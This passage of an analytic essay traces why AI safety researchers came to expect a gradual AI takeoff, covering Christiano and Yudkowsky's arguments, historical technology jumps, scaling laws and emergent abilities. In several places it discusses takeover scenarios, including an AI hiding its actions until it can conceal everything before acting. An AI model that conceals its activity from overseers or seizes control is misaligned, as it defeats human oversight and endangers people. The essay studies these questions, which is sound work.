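| Did individuals change their minds, or did the membership change? | People who held the old view adopt the new one | Newcomers hold the new view and doubters leave |
| Did the view yield to contrary evidence? | Confidence falls roughly in proportion to the evidence | People dismiss strong evidence, or give up the view over something slight |

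The timing of a shift in opinion is hard to interpret when evidence and rewards arrive together, as they did with oncogenes. Timing is more informative when most people changed their minds before the main results appeared, though they may have been responding to a good argument. A shift that follows new evidence may still be a mistake, like the one Zollman's four researchers made.

One can ask people to explain their view and answer objections to find out whether they had independent grounds for it. People who cite the same paper may all have checked it, so a shared citation is not enough to show deference. If many people repeat the same mistake, however, they probably copied it from a common source.

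Dissent can be difficult even when a field's consensus is sound. Miller notes that the few scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS find it extremely difficult to challenge the majority, which is right. A consensus can also be a fashion where dissent is easy, because people in a cascade follow one another without any pressure. Pressure against dissent matters most when critics have a serious case that others do not hear. Comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously would help to reveal such cases.

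A consensus that shifts because the field's membership changed may still be built on evidence. Newcomers may have studied the evidence before they joined, and may have had less invested in the old view. It matters whether they already held the new belief when they joined or adopted it later, and why other researchers left.

The last question can show which kind of fashion is involved. People in a cascade are likely to change their minds easily, because so little evidence supports their agreement. People who fear punishment for dissenting, or who have built careers on a view, are likely to hold on to it even when the contrary evidence is strong. A well-founded consensus should survive a weak objection and give way to a strong one, so interpreting the response requires judging how good the objection was.

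No single sign settles whether a consensus rests on evidence or fashion, because most signs could appear under either. If critics who stay silent are twice as likely under fashion as under evidence, finding them doubles the odds of fashion. Five independent signs of that strength would multiply the odds by 32, but the signs are rarely independent. A single dominant funder, for example, could discourage dissent, attract newcomers who already agree, and promote the arguments that everyone repeats.

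### Causes and truth

A belief can fail all five tests and still be true. Rejecting a claim merely because of how people came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. Many scientists took up oncogene research to get grants and jobs, but the theory's central idea was right. Fujimura quotes articles by J. Michael Bishop as examples of how supporters promoted the theory. Bishop and Harold Varmus shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for showing that cancer genes carried by viruses come from normal cells.

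How a belief spread still matters to anyone who was relying on the agreement. If people would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, their agreement is no evidence either way, and an outsider should judge the claim by the arguments alone. This makes the claim less certain than the consensus made it look, but doesn't refute it. Someone who had already checked the arguments has no reason to change their mind, unless the incentives that produced the agreement also distorted the evidence, as in Miller's tobacco example.

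Evidence and incentives can also each be enough to produce the same belief. A student in 1983 might have found the case for oncogenes convincing, and might also have joined the field for the funding even if the case had been weak. Removing either one alone would not have changed what the student did.

When evidence and incentives both favor a belief, it is difficult to work out how much of a field's consensus each explains. Suppose the evidence alone would persuade 70% of researchers, incentives alone would persuade 60%, and the two are independent. Then either would be enough to persuade 42%, only the evidence would persuade 28%, and only the incentives would persuade 18%, so 88% hold the belief in total. Removing the incentives would lower that share by 18 percentage points, and removing the evidence would lower it by 28. These drops add up to only 46 points because the other 42% would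 still hold the belief if just one cause were removed. Showing that most researchers had an incentive to believe something therefore doesn't show that most of them believed it because of the incentive. Comparing people who saw the same evidence but had different incentives is more informative.

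## How strong were the arguments for gradual takeoff?

Until 2018 the best-known case for gradual takeoff was Hanson's, and parts of it had become outdated. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely once machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In February 2018 Christiano published a case that did not depend on uploading, and at about the same time AI Impacts published a critical review of the arguments for a sudden jump. If arguments changed researchers' minds, these two pieces probably account for much of the change.

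### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasoned in three steps:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so someone will build the worse version first.
2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth and military power almost as great.
3. The world will therefore already have changed radically by the time the strongest AI arrives.

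Christiano argued that investors would help make takeoff gradual. If someone can raise a sum *X* to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising *X*/2 to train a weaker one that could still transform the world, because it would earn enormous profits in those six months.

The first step is hard to deny. The conclusion depends mostly on the second, which is open to doubt because a slightly worse AI might be much less useful. It also depends on how long before the strongest AI the worse one is built. A gap of one week would satisfy the first step, but the takeoff would not be slow.

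Christiano often answered the standard reasons for expecting a jump by applying the same reasoning again. He argued that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. If general intelligence is far more useful than narrow skill, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it, so it will first appear in a weak and expensive form. By the time AI replaces the last humans in some process, they will be adding only a modest amount to its output, so removing them won't cause a surge. Others thought AI might depend on one missing insight, a "secret sauce". Christiano replied that this seemed historically uncommon and asked for examples. He told one reader that even one economically important case of an algorithm jumping in this way would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

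Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is only about a third the size of a human's, yet chimpanzees are vastly worse at making technology. If AI followed the same path, a system just below human level would be nearly useless and the next one could take over the world. He replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture. Selection acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, and it doesn't favor traits because they would help distant descendants. Abilities that aren't being selected for can change abruptly. He expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly because developers will be aiming for it throughout.

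This weakens the analogy but doesn't show that intelligence increases smoothly. One reader pointed out that most people have brains about the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Christiano accepted that his reply was a bit weaker in this case, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than to selecting chimpanzees for it.

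AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviewed eleven arguments for a jump in progress on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It found none convincing but called the question open. It also gave an economic reason to expect smooth progress in whatever people value. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun will be far better but also far more expensive. Value for money therefore won't jump even if bullet speed does. The argument holds only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance.

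The review started from the claim that jumps are extremely rare in technology generally. At that point the researchers had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, and they were still looking for more.

### How often does technology jump?

The evidence for that claim came from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which reached its main results in April 2020. The researchers measured each jump by how far it ran ahead of the previous trend:

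size in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years elapsed.

In their example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

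AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for abrupt-looking graphs and offering rewards, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Discover magazine put the rewards at $50 to $500 for a strong example. AI Impacts then picked measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data, so its results probably overstate how often technology jumps.

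The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%) and came from ten events.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
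| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
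| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these jumps did little for the people who paid for them. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but the shells carried a small payload and could hit only city-sized targets. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

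The wider data show the same pattern. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all the other measures averaged 0.7. The six measures of how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. Six is a small sample, but this is what we would expect if Christiano was right, in his reply about evolution, that progress is smoother in whatever people are directly trying to improve.

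Other results were less favourable to him. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) concluded that large jumps were more common than Grace had previously thought, though still not very common. A trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of the average trend's progress. The second figure is more relevant to AI, because the question is whether AI will pass human level in a jump, not whether a jump will happen in a given year. Grace also found that 15 of the trends had sharply changed speed at some point, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign that faster progress will follow.

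*A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, in which 12 showed big jumps. The author guessed that about four of them (8% of the sample) would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, which one person replied was reasonable but might be too high. In the comments on the 2021 exchange *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, someone with a similar sample of 50 objected that big jumps were much more common than the 5% that participants kept mentioning. Estimates of how common big jumps are depend heavily on how big a jump has to be and which technologies one counts.

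None of these percentages is the probability of a fast takeoff. AI could make a century's progress at once and still fall short of human level, or it could improve itself very rapidly along a smooth curve.

### Smooth inputs and sudden effects

Two of the ten events show how gradual improvement in a technology can have a sudden effect. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete. Planes became faster and flew further for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. The first to make the crossing non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner.

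Missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already moving extremely fast when its engines stop. By Grace's rough calculation, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. A slightly worse missile would have fallen into the sea rather than arriving slightly later. The first missile that could make the trip cut the time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

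In general, if an effect *E* depends on an ability *c*, then

*dE/dt* = *dE/dc* × *dc/dt*.

Christiano's argument moves from a premise about capability (*c*) to a conclusion about its effect (*E*). Steady progress keeps *dc/dt* moderate, but *E* can still rise sharply wherever *dE/dc* is large. Grace pointed out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in 1957, but they knew how fast a missile had to go, whereas nobody knows what level of capability would let an AI take over the world.

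### Would evolution have done better if it had tried?

The most careful criticism of Christiano's reply about chimpanzees is *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), by the researcher Richard Ngo, which splits the reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, so evolution missed an easy improvement because it wasn't selecting for that ability. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%, and called such estimates very rough. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

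The first claim could fail because culture may be nearly useless to animals that can't copy one another accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles this from 10 learners to 20. A modest gain in memory or social skill could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. Similarly, a new AI skill might become valuable only once several others are good enough.

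Ngo doubted the second claim because researchers also miss things. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while everyone overlooks an idea, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Researchers also don't design neural networks in detail. They choose a training target and hope that useful abilities develop, so their position is somewhat like evolution's.

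All this moved Ngo only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He had shown that Christiano's reply was uncertain, not that AI will repeat the human leap. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope later made Christiano's reply more specific. He argued that what other animals learn is lost when they die, so only genes can carry progress forward, and that the human leap came from escaping this limit. A critic called this misleading about evolutionary history. Readers did not have Pope's argument before 2022.

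### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, and the two then argued live. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains the fullest case against the essay.

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, but expected them to make little difference. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, there was a pile of uranium that was almost critical. He argued that a predecessor with 95% of the technology often doesn't have even 10% of the impact. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and chimpanzees, despite their similarity to humans, have not gone a tenth of the way to the Moon. A small gain in ability can also change an AI's behaviour completely, because an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide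 everything before it acts.

On self-improvement, he compared two nuclear reactors, one in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and one in which it produces 1.001. If each starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first will probably have none left, while the second will have about 22 million. On evolution, he argued that whatever natural selection was optimizing for, humans show that adding relatively few genes to a chimpanzee-like design can produce competence in an enormous range of new subjects. He thought AI researchers might come across a similarly small change with similarly broad effects.

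His broadest objection was that Christiano had treated smooth progress as the default and then shown that various arguments against it were inconclusive. Someone could just as easily assume a fast takeoff and show that the arguments for a slow one were inconclusive. This is a fair criticism of the structure of Christiano's essay. The historical record gives some support for treating smooth progress as the default, but Grace's figures show that this support is not overwhelming.

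Some of Yudkowsky's examples are weaker than they sound. Amazon's value shows how much one company can win, but online shopping as a whole grew over many years. He granted that an industry might make money on the way to its most powerful technology, but thought this would not stop that technology from killing everyone. So the disagreement was partly about whether gradual progress would help prevent catastrophe.

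Christiano had a good answer on self-improvement. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they were, and asked why this should happen only when AI could double its abilities in ten seconds instead of a year. The reactor example doesn't settle this. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, the number of neutrons takes almost 700 generations to double. A reactor is fast only because its generations are so short, whereas a generation in AI research might take months.

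But his own picture was hardly slow by ordinary standards. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, the total would be

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

Some bottleneck would presumably keep the speed from becoming infinite, but most of the acceleration could still happen within a year. Ngo had suggested calling both men's positions fast takeoff and comparing them with the more ordinary view that AI will merely make the economy grow at a faster exponential rate.

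Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about recent history. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the language model GPT-3 had surprised gradualists. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how sharply DeepMind's programs had broken the trend in board games. He argued that progress should speed up when a large team takes over a problem from individual programmers, but that by the time of very powerful AI everyone would already be spending heavily. Yudkowsky said he had no strong prediction about the shape of the curve for Go. When Christiano proposed bets about 2025, they had trouble finding anything they would predict differently. The exchange could clarify both positions for a reader, but it provided little new evidence for either.

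### Three and a half years without a full reply

Readers of Christiano's essay had to wait until late 2021 for these objections. Bensinger had posted short remarks from MIRI in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), which he said were not "a proper response". In them, Yudkowsky welcomed AI Impacts' review for raising the level of the debate and hoped to write more soon. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, said that people usually misunderstood his position when they called it a belief in discontinuity. He mainly expected new kinds of system to learn much faster from the start, rather than a single system to leap ahead during its training. He thought a new system might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon. Grace replied that she had also been thinking of one system doing much better than the last. A longer answer from MIRI might have cleared up such misunderstandings much earlier.

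Bensinger later explained that MIRI had not had time to write a rebuttal, and that its silence didn't mean it agreed with Christiano. But in 2019 one reader asked on LessWrong where the rebuttals were, adding that the longer none appeared, the less likely they thought it was that supporters of fast takeoff were right. Another wrote that most of their work now assumed continuous takeoff, because they had no model of their own that predicted a fast one.

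MIRI's silence is only weak evidence that it had no strong answer. Suppose MIRI had a 60% chance of replying within three years if it had a strong answer, and a 40% chance if it didn't. The lack of a reply would then multiply the odds of a strong answer by 0.4/0.6, which reduces an even chance to 40%. MIRI's stated reason for not replying should make the reduction smaller still. MIRI had also already published a detailed case in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which tried to work out how much additional intelligence each improvement would bring. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had not engaged with it.

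The silence probably had a larger effect through what people read. A newcomer in 2019 could find a clear, recent essay for slow takeoff and no equally recent answer to it. The essay's supporters were not trying to hide the other side, and Christiano asked people to explain the core case for fast takeoff, which he wrote that he didn't feel he understood. When Yudkowsky finally replied, he said that he was tired, that his much longer essays had failed to persuade people, and that there would always be another argument for slow takeoff to answer.

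### Could argument change anyone's mind?

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thought people's views on takeoff were too deeply held for individual observations to change them much. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), he guessed that researchers' intuitions come more from how they do mathematics than from specific facts about the world, and that clever people can reinterpret most new facts to fit those intuitions. He cited the lack of progress between Christiano and Yudkowsky, though a commenter doubted that the two had discussed takeoff speeds at all between 2018 and 2021.

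The LessWrong comments on Christiano's essay give Kulveit partial support. One reader who had begun "from a position of ignorance" moved strongly towards continuous takeoff. Several others said the reply about chimpanzees was new to them, and one thought the essay had shifted many people's opinions significantly. But a reader who already knew Christiano's view had expected him to make a better case for it, and became less inclined to believe it. Only a handful of people chose to comment, but their comments suggest that the essay persuaded people, especially those without a settled view.

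### How far should a careful reader have moved?

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguished a sudden emergence of AGI from an "explosive aftermath", in which AI's abilities increase very rapidly once AGI exists. The older literature often combined the two, though either could happen without the other.

The case against AGI emerging suddenly was fairly good. Large jumps are uncommon in things that people are working hard to improve, and weaker AI systems would attract investment long before AGI. The arguments for sudden emergence had also received little scrutiny. In a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris), Garfinkel said it was unclear why anyone should expect a single system to make a massive leap, and that very few sceptical experts had worked through the classic arguments point by point.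 Anyone who was confident of such a leap because of those arguments should have become much less confident, even before seeing the published scaling laws.

The case against an explosion afterwards was much weaker. AI Impacts replied mainly that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. Christiano replied that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement, but this doesn't show how long the interval between them would be. His four-year doubling also depends both on smooth progress in the technology and on how quickly the economy adopts AI.

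Someone who gave fast takeoff, in Christiano's sense, an 80% chance in 2017 could therefore reasonably have lowered that to between a third and a half by 2021. The arguments did not justify treating fast takeoff as a remote possibility. Christiano himself still gave it about a one-in-three chance, so anyone who became much more confident of a slow takeoff than he was must have had some reason beyond these arguments.

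## Did the belief come before or after the evidence on scaling?

Scaling laws are empirical findings that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing power, data and model size grow. Most of them appeared after researchers had come to expect a slow takeoff, so they are unlikely to explain that change of opinion, although a few influential people knew about them early.

### The order of publication

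In 2008, Hanson argued against a sudden jump. AI Impacts had begun researching technological jumps by 2015, according to its *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). AI Impacts published its review of the arguments on 23 February 2018, and Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" the next day.

Few people seem to have changed their position at that point. Grace (2018) called the debate disappointing in *Will AI see sudden progress?* because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, which introduced his essay to other researchers, Christiano wrote that lots of people in AI safety had "strongly opposing views". But on 25 May 2019, Adamczewski wrote that arguments that did not assume a sudden jump had recently become prominent.

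Only one major study of scaling came out before the two essays of February 2018. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large datasets, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the amount of data. In May 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. The analysis did not measure how much the systems improved.

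The best-known result is from January 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) showed how a language model's error depends on its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in Kaplan's experiments. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al.) corrected part of Kaplan's result.

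| Date | Statements of the gradual view | Evidence on scaling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Hanson argues against a sudden jump | |
| 2015 or earlier | AI Impacts begins studying historical jumps | |
| December 2017 | | Hestness and colleagues find power laws in four fields |
| February 2018 | AI Impacts' review and Christiano's essay | |
| May 2018 | | OpenAI's analysis of training compute |
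| May 2019 | Adamczewski describes the shift | |
| January 2020 | | Kaplan and colleagues |
| May 2020 | | GPT-3 |
| March 2022 | | Hoffmann and colleagues |

Hestness and colleagues published only two months before Christiano, and they presented their results mainly as a guide to how much data and hardware a company should buy. Christiano's argument that someone will build a slightly worse version of a technology first does not depend on their results.

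### What some researchers knew earlier

Publication dates could be misleading if influential researchers had seen the evidence in private. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote a long document arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that AI would keep improving if developers kept adding computing power. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Amodei never released it. Christiano also worked at OpenAI and may well have known the argument. Kaplan and colleagues thank Christiano and Cotra for discussions and feedback on drafts, so at least two prominent thinkers on takeoff saw their results before publication.

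For most other researchers, the private evidence probably made little difference. Ngo recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told its safety team that human-level AI might be about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic to this view, apart from its co-founder Shane Legg. If so, many safety researchers were coming to expect a gradual takeoff while they still doubted that scaling would work.

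Some people had made the case for scaling even earlier. In 2017 a couple of leading machine-learning researchers in AI safety argued that human-level AI might be only five years away. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also alarmed people, and someone later called the episode the "Great AI Timelines Scare". That year Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked colleagues to draw curves showing how likely human-level AI was by each date, without seeing one another's curves. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these, and Ord's own answer, was 2034, then 17 years away.

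These figures are about timelines, so the 55 years between the earliest and latest answers show how much the staff disagreed about dates, not how long they thought takeoff would last.

If anything, very short timelines made a slow takeoff harder to believe in. Someone in 2017 might have expected human-level AI in 2022 and thought the economy would double in a single year soon afterwards. For this to count as slow by Christiano's test, world output would have had to start growing by about 19% a year almost immediately. Someone who expected the same events in 2050 would have had decades for that growth to begin. So the researchers most impressed by scaling in 2017 had no obvious reason to become gradualists in Christiano's sense.

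Not everyone thought human-level AI was close. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argued that if it were, ground-breaking advances should be appearing all the time, yet nothing comparable to AlphaGo's 2016 victory had followed in more than two years. People still disagreed about how fast AI was improving when Christiano's essay came out, so it is unlikely that they all accepted his conclusion because they agreed on the evidence about scaling.

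### What scaling laws imply

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a piece of text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when nothing else was in short supply, loss fell with computing power *C* as

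*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05,

where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

The scaling results are some evidence against the oldest picture of takeoff, in which a small team builds a superintelligence with very little computing power. If better AI requires vastly more hardware, the leading projects will be large and expensive, and outsiders will probably notice them. Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs reduced error but did not make it fall any faster as data grew. Both results count somewhat against the idea that a single missing insight would suddenly make AI far more capable,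 though experiments on existing designs can't rule out a much better one that nobody has tried.

The scaling law relates loss to computing power, not to time, so it can't be used to predict how fast takeoff will be. A thousandfold increase in computing power should cut the loss by 29% whether the increase takes ten years or ten days. If AI systems began designing better chips and training methods, progress could become extremely fast and still follow the law.

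No one can safely extend the curve to superintelligence either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, usually with a floor below which loss can't fall. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). By later estimates, training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Their calculation therefore implied that the trend would break within a few times GPT-3's training compute, or within about thirty times at most.

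Hoffmann and colleagues found a mistake in how people were using the scaling laws. Kaplan's results implied that with ten times the computing power, developers should make a model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only about twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice was wrong because it relied on results from early in training, before the models had finished improving. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, trained on four times as much data with the same computing power. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

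This is weak evidence for both sides. Leading companies had overlooked a simple improvement for about two years, which supports Ngo's doubt that developers would promptly find every easy gain. But when someone did find it, the resulting model was only moderately better than its competitors.

### How smooth improvement can become a jump

Suppose an AI has to complete 20 steps in a row and fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who tested only single steps would see an improvement of 9 percentage points, even though the system had gone from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it.

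Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out the longest task that a system can complete half the time. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps is

*H* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

This gives about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task roughly ten times as long.

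The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by having them look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in the main experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. They became less reliable after making mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, could do more than 100 because of a change in method rather than progress along a scaling curve.

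How sudden such a jump is depends on how fast reliability improves. Going from 90% to 99% means cutting the error rate tenfold. If errors fell only as fast as Kaplan's average loss, this would take 10^20 times as much computing power, and nobody would ever see the jump. Errors on particular tasks can fall much faster than the average loss, but the scaling law doesn't show how much faster. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning in their paper, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth in total without revealing which technologies are behind it.

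### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected examples of what seemed to be sudden jumps in ability. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones wouldn't have predicted it. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. In another test, models had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

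Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model gets no credit for a five-digit sum with four correct digits, so its score can stay near zero while it gets steadily more digits right, as in the 20-step task. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

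Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six of their tasks, the models' loss was improving while their accuracy stayed flat, but pointed out that this did not help predict when the accuracy would rise.

Later work suggests that scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on broad tests in English and Chinese using accuracy and two smooth measures. On all three, performance began to improve only once the model's loss fell below a certain level. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and others acknowledged that specific abilities were much harder to predict than loss.

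Chance also affects how abilities emerge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. On some tasks, one group of models did well and another did badly, so the same task could show a smooth trend or a jump depending on which models a researcher compared. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that when an ability appears during training is also partly random. Altering a few internal components could bring out an ability before the model would have developed it on its own.

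In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) thought both sides paid too much attention to test scores. They wanted evidence that something inside the model had reorganised, and noted that hardly anyone had looked for it in most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list. As of November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still consider the question of which jumps reflect real internal changes open. They accept that some jumps do not depend on the scoring, because researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures and inside models during training.

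Barez and colleagues also describe how sudden gains can occur alongside a smooth loss curve. A model may learn each skill abruptly but learn different skills at different times. If it has a thousand equally important skills to learn, each accounts for only 0.1% of the total improvement, so the loss curve looks smooth. The implications for takeoff depend on how the skills combine. If each is useful separately, AI's effect on the world will grow gradually, but if taking over a research laboratory requires all thousand, little may happen until the model learns the last one.

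A sudden jump in scores that comes from all-or-nothing marking can matter just as much outside a test. A customer may have no use for a program that is 95% correct, and an attack on a computer network may fail because of one wrong step. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reason to think that the right measurements make such successes easier to foresee, but they did not show that the effects will arrive gradually.

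### Cause or confirmation?

Kaplan's paper on scaling laws can't have started the move towards slow takeoff, because the main arguments and the first signs of a shift came before it. The idea of scaling may have influenced Christiano, since he worked alongside people who believed in it. But the wider change between 2018 and 2019 is easier to explain by the published arguments, or by social causes, than by a hypothesis that few safety researchers had yet accepted.

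After January 2020, it is harder to tell whether the belief or the evidence came first. In the August 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, most respondents said they had become less worried about the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, but by then they could have read both Christiano's essay and the GPT-3 paper. People who joined the field later learned about the gradual view and the scaling curves at about the same time, and for them the evidence may well have come first.

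Scaling laws partly confirmed the views of people who already expected gradual progress. The laws supported the claim that advanced AI would come from large, costly projects whose earlier systems everyone could see, but did little to support the claim that the world would have years of extraordinary growth before the strongest systems arrived. Yudkowsky's forecast was mostly about what would happen once AI could improve itself, and all the models in these studies were far from being able to do that.

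Smooth loss curves should therefore have changed a careful reader's view only slightly. Suppose someone thought such curves were 95% likely if takeoff was going to be slow and 75% likely if it was going to be fast. Seeing them would multiply the odds of a slow takeoff by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, which raises a 50% chance to 56%. GPT-3's unexpected skills might reasonably have reversed part of that increase.

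## Does training in machine learning lead people to expect smooth progress?
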